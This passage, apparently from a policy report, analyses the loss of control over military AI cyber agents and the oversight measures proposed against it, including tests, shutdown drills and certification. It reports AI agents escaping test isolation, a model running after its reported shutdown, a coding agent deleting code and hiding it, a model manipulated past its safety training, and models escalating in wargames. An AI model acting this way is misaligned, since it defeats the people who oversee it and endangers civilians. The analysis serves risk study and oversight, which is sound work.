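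### The unilateralist's curse

Even if most governments are careful, the least careful one may decide what happens to all of them. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse. It can occur even when no one is reckless, because when many people independently judge whether something is safe, the one who goes ahead is likely to be the one who most overestimated its safety. Rendall and colleagues apply the curse to superintelligence, whose safety even responsible governments are likely to disagree about.

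Suppose that control of a certain self-copying agent is in fact inadequate, and that each of five states has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it adequate. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

With ten states it is about 65 percent. Each government could truthfully say that it gets such decisions right nine times out of ten.

Errors will often be correlated, because states may rely on the same tests, published research or even the same model. If all five always make the same judgement, the chance that at least one deploys falls to 10 percent, but all five are then wrong together. Independent states would all be wrong together only once in 100,000 cases. The average number of states that deploy by mistake is 0.5 either way, because correlated mistakes happen less often but involve many more states. If there were an even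 chance that the states shared a source or judged independently, at least one would deploy in about 26 percent of cases.

The curse applies only when one state's mistake harms the others. It would apply to an agent that spread as NotPetya did, but not to one that only wiped its own operator's disks. A state can guard against the curse by treating other states' restraint as evidence that a tool is unsafe. If two states are equally good judges, began with no view either way and have looked at different evidence, one state's doubts should cancel the other's confidence. Secrecy makes this hard, since a government rarely knows whether its rival rejected a tool as unsafe or never thought of it. Rivalry makes it harder still, because a state may see others' restraint as an opportunity.

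### Danzig's "Technology Roulette"

In *Technology Roulette*, a 2018 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig argued that military superiority doesn't protect a country from accidents. He accepted that the United States had good reasons to seek better technology than its rivals. But superiority works largely by deterring deliberate attacks, and deterrence can't prevent a malfunction.

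Danzig expected complex, unfamiliar technologies to produce accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage, and the American military to lose control of some of what it built. He thought keeping people involved in decisions would help less than officials hoped. As more militaries adopt such technologies, each country also becomes exposed to the others' mistakes, since an escaped computer virus or pathogen may spread across borders. He recommended that the United States plan for such accidents together with other countries, including its adversaries.

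A country that makes its own AI systems safe gains only limited protection, because accidents in other countries can spread to it. Suppose that five countries, including the United States, each have an independent 2 percent chance per year of an accident that spreads to everyone. The chance of at least one such accident is about 9.6 percent a year. If the United States makes its own systems perfectly safe, the risk falls only to about 7.8 percent. If it also helps the other four halve their risk, the total falls to about 3.9 percent. But helping a rival build safer weapons may make those weapons more useful, so a government would want to share methods that prevent accidents but do little to improve an attack.

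His argument gives countries more reason to care about their rivals' safety than to hold back alone. If the United States held back, that wouldn't prevent accidents by the other four unless they slowed down in response.

### Is it an arms race?

Some researchers deny that the United States and China are in an AI arms race. Rendall and colleagues note that neither country has imposed the secrecy and controls that surrounded nuclear weapons, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China. China also does not appear, at least in public, to be trying to reach superintelligence first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of a race is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they benefit if the government sees competition with China as urgent.

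This objection is strong against claims about superintelligence but weaker against claims about cyber operations, where both countries are clearly interested in using AI. Even there, "race" may be the wrong word. If militaries benefit from AI mainly by learning to use it well, a country can copy an invention a year later and lose little. Katzke and Futerman make a similar point about the economy, where they expect gradual progress to spread between countries before any of them gains a decisive lead. Under the decision rule, the disadvantage of waiting would be real but small.

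Talk of a race can also help start one. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to if the idea of a race takes hold. A Chinese planner who reads that the Pentagon expects a race and has accepted "imperfect alignment" has reason to see waiting as riskier. If China then sped up, that would seem to confirm the Pentagon's view. It is hard to test how often this happens, since the planner may care more about what the United States buys and deploys than about what it says.

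A further objection is that a state that hurries may help its rival. An attack agent that fails on an enemy's network may leave the enemy with a copy to study, and it may expose other operations that used the same methods. The same reasoning applies to the rival's failures, so the cost of waiting should reflect the chance that the rival's system won't work. Suppose that a rival's deployment costs a state 40 if the rival keeps control and benefits it by 30 if the rival loses control. If the rival has a 70 percent chance of keeping control, then

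*W* = 0.7 × 40 − 0.3 × 30 = 19.

If that chance is 50 percent, *W* falls to 5, and the threshold for deployment rises from 0.71 to 0.85. Officials who know how often their own agents fail but assume that a rival's work perfectly will overestimate how much they would lose by waiting. The calculation changes if a rival's failure would harm everyone, which was Danzig's concern.

But restraint can also leave a state exposed. If an enemy's AI agents can find and use a flaw within minutes, a country that requires human approval for every defensive step may lose its networks before its staff can respond. Rendall and colleagues discuss a related argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to work on safety. They reply that he assumed the government would want to. The January memorandum partly supports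 their doubt, since it claims a lead and proposes to extend it.

The danger of being exposed to fast attacks is a better argument for deploying defensive agents early than for deploying attack agents early. An agent that disconnects a state's own infected computers gives it a fast defence. An agent that attacks foreign networks doesn't stop an incoming attack, except perhaps by deterring it or disrupting the attacker's computers. Officials who cite the speed of the threat to justify both kinds of agent are treating the risk of waiting as if it were the same for both.

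### China and the US–China dialogue

Chinese military policy on AI agents is much harder to establish than American policy, and the public evidence is mixed. Chinese defence experts have expressed distrust of military AI, and in 2024 President Xi agreed with President Biden that people should keep control of nuclear weapons. Chinese strategists also value what Katzke and Futerman call asymmetric strategic stability, in which the great powers remain vulnerable to one another. A government with this view would have reason to fear an American breakthrough, and might respond to one by building up arms or offering to negotiate.

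The intrusions linked to China suggest that some Chinese hackers, whoever directs them, let AI agents make most tactical decisions. This is compatible with caution about nuclear weapons, and American policy is similar in this respect.

Axios and Reuters reported that, after a summit between Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China about AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The United States calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while a Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

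An incident channel is a modest step, but it requires little trust from either side. A government can use it to report that an agent has acted outside its scope without revealing how the agent works, though it would have to admit to running one. An agreement to limit offensive agents would require much more trust, because each side would need some way to check that the other was complying. Until they find one, each will have to guess how much it would lose by holding back.

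## What could happen if control fails during a military operation?

Most failures of control in a military cyber operation would probably do limited damage, but a few could cause harm that far outweighs the operation's benefits. The worst outcomes have the least evidence. AI agents have already attacked the wrong targets, but none is publicly known to have provoked a war or survived for months after its owner tried to shut it down.

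A 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents, or HACCAs, describes three ways a state could lose control. An agent could depart from its operators' goals, an adversary could manipulate it, or several agents that each work as designed could interact in a way nobody planned.

### Damage to the wrong target

An agent could damage a system outside its orders before anyone stops it. In the HACCA report's example, an agent sent to disrupt a foreign military network spreads into civilian systems and shuts down hospitals.

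The 2026 incidents and the British tests are good evidence that agents will enter systems their orders do not cover, but weaker evidence of how much damage an agent would do on a military mission.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that software can interpret a computer network more easily than a battlefield, because network traffic is labeled and follows fixed rules. This should prevent some mistakes, though the labels may not show which civilians depend on a machine.

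### Interference with the state's own operations

An AI agent could disable a server that the same state's spies have been monitoring for years. It could also alert the enemy, who might search the network and find both intrusions. This can happen only when two operations share a target or equipment and the people running one know too little about the other, which is common because the operations are secret. Even close allies may be reluctant to tell each other where they are operating, according to the HACCA report, and existing arrangements for avoiding clashes assume a small number of participants.

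The number of possible conflicts grows much faster than the number of operations. Ten operations form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. If one pair in a thousand conflicts, a state with ten operations will probably have no conflicts, but a state with a hundred should expect about five.

No military AI agent is publicly known to have wrecked its own side's operation, but civilian software has harmed the people it was meant to serve. A coding agent made by Replit deleted a company's code without permission and then tried to cover this up. In 2010, a McAfee antivirus update mistook a core Windows file for a virus and made customers' computers restart continually. A military agent that can disconnect infected machines could similarly mistake healthy machines for infected ones and disconnect them across a whole headquarters.

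### An agent turned against its owner

An agent in an enemy's network has to read data that the enemy can change. To turn the agent against its owner, the enemy would have to notice it and alter its behaviour before the owner could react. The agent would also need access to something worth attacking, such as its owner's computers.

Rendall and colleagues cite extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate frontier models. The Chinese group that misused Claude Code in 2025 got a model to ignore its safety training during a real operation. But the group was the model's user and could choose what to ask it. An enemy trying to manipulate a military's agent would usually see only part of what the agent reads and wouldn't know its orders. No public evidence shows that one state has taken over another's agent by manipulating it.

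An enemy seems more likely to succeed partially than to redirect an agent outright. For example, it may feed the agent false documents, which the owner's analysts may trust because their own agent collected them.

Defenders have good reason to interfere with hostile agents. Dubber and Lazar recommend research into corrupting the data that an agent relies on, to make it erratic or less effective. This could protect the defender's network but increase the danger to others, because an erratic agent that can delete files may do more harm to a neighbouring hospital than one that follows its orders.

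### Retaliation for an act nobody ordered

Suppose an agent is ordered to copy files from an enemy's air-defence headquarters but disables the radars instead. The enemy will probably retaliate if it detects the damage, blames the agent's owner, considers the act deliberate or inexcusable, and thinks retaliating is worth the risk.

These conditions rarely all hold. The HACCA report notes that decades of hacking between rival states have seldom led to serious escalation. No government treated NotPetya as grounds for war. But *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that a peaceful outcome doesn't prove the pressure to escalate was low, because efforts to calm the crisis may have been strong enough to offset it. The paper also warns that autonomous systems in a proxy war could misidentify a target and attack a great power's forces.

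Other governments may not believe a state that says its agent acted by mistake, since a deliberate attacker would have good reason to say the same. Suppose the victim initially thinks that an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely. If every state that caused an accident would admit it, and 80 percent of deliberate attackers would falsely claim one, then hearing the claim should raise the victim's estimate of an accident only from 50 percent to

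1 / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 56 percent.

The victim may be unable to tell from the traces on its computers whether the agent was following orders. An agent that breaks its rules to finish a task still chooses targets and tries alternatives, so its actions can look just as purposeful as those of an obedient agent. The owner could show the victim its orders, but this would expose its methods, and the victim might suspect a forgery. Because the owner did order the intrusion, it can only claim that it intended a smaller offence. The owner would be more convincing if it did something a deliberate attacker would avoid, such as giving the victim the means to remove every copy of the agent.

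Automation may also leave officials less time to verify what happened, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026). Automated systems and hurried people could then escalate a conflict by reacting to one another, without any AI deciding to start it. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) adds that states have not made clear which acts involving AI they would consider intolerable. A victim might bomb the data centre running a runaway agent and consider this self-defence, while the agent's owner considers it an act of war.

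The most dangerous case involves nuclear weapons. According to the HACCA report, governments would probably have time to calm a crisis caused by an attack on banks or hospitals. The report describes a greater danger in attacks on military networks that serve both conventional and nuclear forces. An agent sent to disrupt conventional communications might interfere with nuclear ones, and the victim might conclude that a first strike had begun. A Russian missile would take about 25 minutes to reach the United States, so leaders might have to decide on a response before anyone could find out what the agent was doing.

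This would require the networks to be connected and the accident to happen at a very tense moment. There is some evidence that nuclear systems are vulnerable. In the 1990s, the United States found a flaw that might have let outsiders send launch orders to its submarines. But senior American commanders have called the cyber threat to their current nuclear command systems "fairly minimal", partly because much of the equipment is old and poorly connected. Modernisation will probably make it more connected.

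A hotline helps only if both sides use it. The United States and Russia extended their direct link in 2013 to cover serious cyber incidents, but the Kremlin indicated in 2024 that the link was not in use.

### What language models do in simulated crises

Officials might ask an AI model how to respond to incidents like these. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence which options leaders consider. Rendall and colleagues worry that leaders will rely too much on such advice if they don't recognise its limitations.

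*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024) describes an early experiment on this, in which five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, made decisions for invented countries in simulations that involved cyberattacks and invasions. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all of them escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear attacks. Developers have since replaced all these models, so the results are weak evidence of how current ones would behave.

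In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals. They played 21 games against one another and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. They also announced what they intended to do, and could lie about it.

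At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. No model made a concession, even when it was losing. Models reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a lower level of escalation, and a rule that simulated accidents raised it to the maximum. Some of the paper's footnotes describe these two cases as GPT-5.2's own choices, but the main text repeatedly attributes them to the rule.

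GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. However, the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

The simulation occasionally created an accident, comparable to an attack that nobody ordered, by replacing a model's choice with a more aggressive one and informing only that model. Accidents occurred in 86 percent of the games, and the models sometimes tried to exploit them. In one case, Gemini reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, and decided to use this impression to secure its territorial gains. If a government might do the same, its rival has reason to be wary even after a real accident.

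A newer and much larger test, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found that models rarely chose to use nuclear weapons. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts, about half of which concerned escalation in a crisis. It varied details such as the country the model was advising and repeated each version five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers and to threaten nuclear force in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

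The two studies' results differ partly because Payne counted games and Jensen and colleagues counted single answers. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players choosing each turn. If each choice had an independent 2 percent chance of being a nuclear attack, about 47 percent of games would include at least one. The rest of the gap probably comes from the models and the set-up. The models in Payne's study competed to win a long game, whereas those in Jensen and colleagues' study answered separate multiple-choice questions.

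In the newer test, the same model also often gave different answers to the same question. All five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the escalation questions. For 24 percent, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked once would see only one of those recommendations.

The models also chose a nuclear threat or attack more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers on average) than when advising the United States (10 percent), though this may partly reflect the countries' real policies. Jensen and colleagues also cite Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English.

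These experiments are better evidence of the advice a model might give than of what a government would do. Real leaders have advisers and allies, and they and their families could die in the war. Payne calls his scenarios "deliberately artificial", and they included a rival whose leaders the models were told were tolerant of risk. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so their figures can't show whether the models were more aggressive than officials would be. The experiments do suggest that a model may seem restrained in one test but give very different advice under a deadline.

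### An agent that persists after recall

OpenAI found an experimental model still running after its reported shutdown in July 2026. This was a mild case of an agent continuing to run after being recalled.

Persisting on other people's computers would be much harder. The agent would need machines to run on and a way to replace those it lost. It would also have to keep pursuing some goal without supervision, and its owner's methods of stopping it would have to fail.

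A HACCA would have most of the necessary abilities. The report defines it as a system that can plan and carry out a cyber campaign against well-defended networks for weeks or months without continuous human oversight. At a minimum, it would match about ten experienced hackers working for several months with up to $1 million. It would also be able to maintain its own infrastructure and obtain more computing power.

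The report roughly estimates that such systems could become feasible between 2028 and 2030. It bases this on the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete half the time. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could complete software tasks of about 6.6 hours. Reaching a month of work, or about 192 hours, would take

log₂(192 / 6.6) ≈ 4.9 doublings.

At seven months per doubling, that gives late 2028. A similar calculation for cyber tasks, starting from 80 minutes and assuming eight months per doubling, gives 2030.

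Progress since then has been faster than the report assumed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) put the time horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated a doubling time of about four months on a stricter version of the same measure. If the time horizon doubled every four months from 16 hours, it would reach a month of work around the middle of 2027.

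But completing half of such tasks may not be enough, because one mistake can expose a whole campaign. At an 80 percent success rate, GPT-5.2 could complete tasks of only 55 minutes. The tests also don't measure whether an agent can stay hidden for months or adapt to people trying to remove it.

An escaped agent will not necessarily cause a disaster. According to the report, early ones might soon run out of money or computing power. Their goals might also drift, which could make them either more or less harmful. If authorities kept removing copies, the agents might survive only as "roaches of the internet", a lasting nuisance that never becomes anything worse.

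Dubber and Lazar are more alarmed. They argue that military AI cyber agents offer a credible path to catastrophe, which they define as an event of low or unknown probability that causes enormous losses. Their argument has five premises:

1. Existing AI tools can already handle almost every stage of a cyberattack, so the main remaining task is to combine them.
2. States want such agents to threaten essential services such as electricity, water and fuel. Smaller states may also want one that retaliates automatically if an enemy destroys their government.
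3. Competition will lead states to deploy these agents before testing them fully.
4. A state could lose control of one during a mission, or the agent could escape while still in development.
5. The escaped agent could spread copies of itself around the world and replace those that defenders removed.

If all five are true, an agent designed to attack essential services could be out of control with nobody able to remove it. Dubber and Lazar contrast this with a runaway physical weapon, which soon needs fuel, ammunition and repairs.

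Events in 2026 have strengthened most of the premises. Dubber and Lazar admitted in 2025 that nobody had yet built a reliable system for directing a whole attack. However, the fully automated attack that Google reported in November 2026 suggests that such a system now exists for simple attacks. The Pentagon's January memorandum supports the premise about haste, and the Hugging Face intrusion showed that agents can escape from a test.

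The premise about essential services has mixed support. States have attacked power grids, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that even states with strong cyber forces have struggled to cause damage that is both severe and well targeted. This difficulty matters less for a runaway agent, which could cause a catastrophe without precise targeting.

The fifth premise is the weakest. Dubber and Lazar concede that running a large model across distant, unreliable computers would be slow and hard to coordinate. They call these problems engineering hurdles and expect well-funded states to overcome them within a few years. They may be right, but no one has publicly demonstrated that a frontier model can keep running this way while skilled defenders try to remove it.

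Dubber and Lazar answer the objection that such agents would be too fragile by pointing to WannaCry and NotPetya, two simple worms that caused more than $14 billion in damage without any ability to adapt. These cases show that a simple program can do great harm, but not that an agent could survive a long effort to remove it. Dubber and Lazar also note that defenders have failed to notice thefts of hundreds of gigabytes of data, so copying a large model might go unnoticed too. But an agent would have to keep running after copying itself, which would give defenders more chances to find it.

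If each of the five premises had an 80 percent chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent (0.8⁵). If the fifth, which is the weak one, had only a 20 percent chance, the total would fall to about 8 percent. That would still justify preparation, given the possible losses.

### A fault that appears after years of trust

A state could also lose control slowly, by coming to depend on a system that works well for years before a serious fault appears. For this to happen, the fault has to stay hidden in ordinary use, and withdrawing the system has to be difficult enough that officials hesitate even after they discover the fault.

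A fault that appears only in a major crisis could stay hidden for a long time. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of such a crisis each year, and the system is certain to fail in the first one. It would still have a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of working perfectly for five years. After those five years of success in peacetime, officials would still have no evidence that the system works in a major crisis, when they may need it most.

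AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes an extreme case of lost control. In one of its two endings, an American company finds evidence that its most advanced AI has been working against it, but keeps using the system because a Chinese rival is close behind. The AI designs a successor loyal to itself. The successor performs so well that the government and military come to rely on it, and by the time it turns on people, they can no longer stop it. In the other ending, the company shuts down the suspect system and builds safer ones.

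The scenario is fiction, so it isn't evidence that any of this will happen. It also assumes an AI that is far more capable than people and hides its goals from them. Control could fail slowly without either condition. Dubber and Lazar cite what Kulveit and colleagues call "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy and government little by little as AI does more of the work.

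Years of good service are still evidence that a system works, and engineers often understand an old system's faults better than a new one's. States are also less likely to depend on a single frontier model for years because these models are replaced often, but that helps only if officials judge each new version separately. A general who has used six versions in three years may feel that he knows the system well, even though he has used the current one for only a few months.

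## What would justify a state's confidence?

A state has good reason to trust its control of an AI agent if its checks would probably have stopped the agent had it been unsafe. Suppose officials think an agent is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a review board approves 99 percent of safe agents and 90 percent of unsafe ones. Approval should then raise their confidence only from 50 percent to

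0.99 / (0.99 + 0.90) ≈ 52 percent.

If the board approved only 10 percent of unsafe agents, its approval would raise officials' confidence that an agent is safe to about 91 percent. The officials might hold the same meeting and sign the same form if the board approved every agent. A safeguard that never stops a deployment may therefore reassure officials without justifying their confidence, unless it reduces the harm when control fails.

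### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The main US rule on military and intelligence uses of AI is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5. It requires agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and give national security staff broad access to frontier models "without delay". Agencies had 120 days to revise their procurement so that they could quickly adopt the newest models from several vendors.

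Agencies must also ensure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines these qualities as follows:

- **Reliability:** the system performs as required, without failure, under given conditions.
- **Robustness:** it keeps up its performance in varied circumstances, including some it was not meant for.
- **Steerability:** people can shape its internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives.
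- **Controllability:** people can monitor its operation and results and "take corrective action as needed".

Even a system with all four qualities might not be under technical control. The definition of controllability sets no time limit, so a unit might meet it even if it could correct an agent only an hour after the agent had shut down a hospital. Robustness concerns performance, and an agent that gets around its restrictions to finish an unfamiliar task is performing well in that sense. The word "designed" is also weak, since OpenAI designed its tests to be isolated and that did not guarantee that they were.

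The memorandum requires rigorous testing to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability, but not robustness, steerability or controllability. Those three appear in a separate order to prioritise research, which suggests that the White House doesn't think the methods for achieving them are mature.

The memorandum's public text doesn't name an official who must certify a system before anyone uses it. It holds commanders and agency heads accountable, but for obligations about free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and privacy. The defense secretary, acting through the NSA's director, and the director of national intelligence must propose standard test methods, which the president's science adviser and the national cyber director then review. The public text doesn't say who decides whether a particular agent has passed. The NSA's director also leads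 Cyber Command, and so helps write the tests while commanding a force that would want its agents to pass them.

NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's October 2024 National Security Memorandum 25 and its associated guidance. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the new memorandum keeps the old one's language on human accountability and civil liberties but drops its "multi-layered pre-deployment review requirements".

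The Pentagon had until September 3, the 90-day deadline, to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons. Other officials had until the same date to issue a governance policy for AI in national security systems, a classified annex, and a plan for computing facilities that would include an AI test range if money was available. The test methods and a strategy for AI risk management and assurance were due by October 3, the 120-day deadline. The Pentagon does not seem to have published an updated directive. Outsiders may never learn whether officials met some of the other deadlines, because the annex is secret and officials need to publish the test methods only "where appropriate".

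CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that the order to update the directive formally puts the policy on a fixed revision cycle for the first time, with a review every year. Yearly reviews could help the rules keep up with new models, or give officials a regular chance to loosen them.

### A removal of safeguards or a more careful stance?

Critics see the memorandum as deregulation. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy law.

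Nguyen and Horowitz give two more favourable assessments in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, thinks the memorandum treats speed and safeguards as "joint requirements rather than a trade-off". Biden's approach relied on voluntary testing of frontier models through a civilian standards body, whereas NSPM-11 brings testing inside the national security agencies and makes assurance a term of the contract. Nguyen writes that, in practice, a system must be tested before deployment, monitored while it runs and "severable the moment it goes wrong".

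Nguyen's version would be a good standard, but it is stricter than the memorandum, which calls for corrective action without requiring that anyone be able to cut off a system immediately. He also lists independent evaluation among the government's new tools. The public text doesn't mention it, though the classified annex might.

Michael Horowitz, who expects militaries to be cautious with AI, sees more continuity with Biden's memorandum than change. He doubts whether this administration will carry out what it has written. Rocco, in *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, also welcomes the orders to update military AI policy and expand technical talent.

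Procurement could make the favourable reading correct. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's client alert, predicts that the memorandum's principles will become contract requirements. An agency could reject a product that failed a controllability test if the contract required the vendor to pass one. A requirement that the vendor only declare its product controllable would probably not keep any products out.

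### Who does the checking?

Even a strict rule needs people to apply it, and the Pentagon has few people to do so. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, reviewed the department's "Responsible AI" policy in October 2026. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February. Those GAO examined included target recognition and AI agents.

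GAO surveyed officials from ten projects. Six had identified risks in using their system in operations, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible AI principles, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. These ten projects can't represent all 378. Some were also at an early stage, but monitoring is much easier to build in then than to add to a finished system.

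*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the division that promotes these principles had filled three of its ten posts by February. A council meant to solve shared problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and 29 of the policy's 64 planned efforts were incomplete in April 2026. The Pentagon agreed to address the staffing and define the council's duties, but had done neither by October 22, according to KJZZ.

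Filling the seven vacancies would not give anyone the power to stop a deployment. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, noted that the principles come from a memo, not a binding instruction. GAO describes the policy as having "a goal of speeding AI adoption" within the law and ethical principles. An office with that goal can still catch faults, and commanders may adopt a tool faster if they know someone has tested it properly, but the office also has a reason to see a rejected system as its own failure.

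Officials sometimes call a safeguard necessary and go ahead without it. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, which now anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them. Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the document calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply any. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

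### Tests and shutdown drills

The most concrete public proposal for AI agents in cyber operations is a list of eight guardrails that Just Security published in August 2026. It concerns the new programme that lets private firms conduct cyber operations under federal control, but most of the guardrails would suit a military unit equally well.

The list begins with testing on realistic, secure "cyber ranges", which simulate real networks so that an agent can attack them without harming anyone. A range can show whether an agent stays on its permitted targets when a forbidden route would be quicker. A useful range would contain decoys, such as a hospital's records, and some tasks that the agent can't complete within the rules, because OpenAI's agents broke out mainly while stuck on tasks like that. It would still leave out whatever its builders don't know about the enemy's network, and the agent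 might recognise it as a test.

A test can stop a deployment only if officials set the pass mark beforehand and accept a failure. In the earlier example, an agent that broke its orders in 10 percent of trials had a 12 percent chance of passing 20 in a row. If its developers can make a small, ineffective change after each failure and try again, the chance that it passes within five attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.9²⁰)⁵ ≈ 48 percent.

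The evaluators should therefore record every attempt, and a retest should use scenarios that the developers have not seen.

Just Security also recommends that operators be able, and trained, to intervene in an agent's work, constrain it or shut it down. A state would need to prove that they can do this under stress. Evaluators could order a halt at a random moment, while the connection is poor and the agent has processes running on several machines, and measure how long the last process takes to stop. They should look at the slowest result, because an average can hide a long delay. If nine drills take two minutes each and the tenth takes three hours, the average is only about 20 minutes.

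A drill like this could stop a deployment, because the result is hard to dispute. An agent would fail if it ran on an air-gapped network and couldn't receive a halt order. Its makers might give it permission to operate that expires after a few hours, so that it stops unless someone renews the permission. But evaluators would have to show that the agent could not alter the timer.

A working shutdown also makes deployment more attractive, as the trade-off between safety and performance would suggest. In the earlier example, with a gain of 10 and a loss of 90, the deployment threshold was 0.90. If a shutdown cuts the loss to 30, the threshold falls to 0.75, and a state that is 80 percent confident will deploy and expect to gain 2. If the shutdown fails in real operations, the loss returns to 90 and the state will lose 10 on average. An untested shutdown switch may therefore be worse than none,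 because officials will take risks they would otherwise have refused.

### Logs, monitoring and outside evaluators

Tamper-proof logs would let investigators reconstruct what an agent did, even if the agent tried to hide it. They are especially useful for estimating how often agents break their orders, but they would miss events on enemy machines that the state can't observe. Logs also don't stop an operation by themselves, and neither does the real-time monitoring that Just Security recommends alongside them. OpenAI, for example, had records of its agents' unauthorised messages for weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Stopping an operation would take a rule like the one Eurasia Review proposed, which reduces an agent's permissions when records are missing.

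Evaluators from outside the programme have less reason to want the agent to pass, and they may think of tests that its developers did not. METR's investigation of OpenAI showed the value of outside evaluation, even though OpenAI chose which dates the investigation covered. Nguyen wants Congress to fund independent evaluation, but Just Security's list does not include independent evaluators.

A military could restrict evaluators further by withholding the orders an agent will receive or the networks it will enter. Without this information, evaluators can report that an agent behaved well on a test range, but not that it will do so on the mission. They could block a deployment if the rules required a favourable report from them, but could only try to persuade a commander who was free to proceed without one.

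### Certification, Congress and narrower targets

Certification can ensure that someone examines the evidence about an agent, though it adds no evidence itself. A proposal in Just Security would have senior officials certify that a system is fit for the programme and political leaders certify that using it is appropriate, with both decisions kept private. An official who has to sign has more reason to ask what the tests left out, and she can refuse. Her signature means little if she has only an hour to read the file or expects to be replaced for refusing. A certificate should also expire when the model changes, since it would otherwise cover a system that nobody has examined.

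Officials would then tell the congressional committees that oversee defence, intelligence, justice, homeland security and foreign affairs whether they had approved or refused the system, and why. Including refusals is useful because Congress could see how often officials reject systems. If they had approved all of the last 50, a committee could ask whether all of them were good enough. A record of refusals would also help show whether the military is too cautious.

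Being notified of an operation doesn't give Congress a veto over it. Members could hold a secret hearing or cut off funding, but the operation may be over before they do either. Nguyen wants Congress to write the memorandum's assurance and accountability measures into law. This would make them harder for a later administration to drop and put them outside the authority of the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board.

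Limiting which targets AI agents may attack would prevent some operations outright. Just Security proposes using agents only against groups where the benefit of acting clearly outweighs the risks, including the risk of losing control. This limit helps even if officials misjudge the agent, because an agent that attacks an isolated criminal server has fewer ways to reach a hospital than one that starts inside a shared data centre. However, an agent that ignores its orders may go beyond the targets officials choose. Officials who want to use a new tool may also decide that the benefits of attacking most targets "clearly" outweigh the risks.

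The last two guardrails deal with failures after they happen. Firms would face stronger penalties for breaking their contracts or acting negligently or recklessly, and stricter duties to report any operation that exceeded its limits. Heavy penalties could undermine reporting, because they give firms a reason to describe an out-of-scope action as planned. Lower penalties for firms that report promptly would reduce this problem. Just Security also recommends as much public disclosure of these incidents as possible, which would help other users of the same model.

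Just Security describes its guardrails as "mission-enabling" and says that some could change as methods of control improve. It advocates careful use of AI agents in US cyber operations. The guardrails could still prevent particular deployments, but they don't specify what failure rate would be too high or who decides if testers and political leaders disagree.

### Is the military holding AI to weaker standards?

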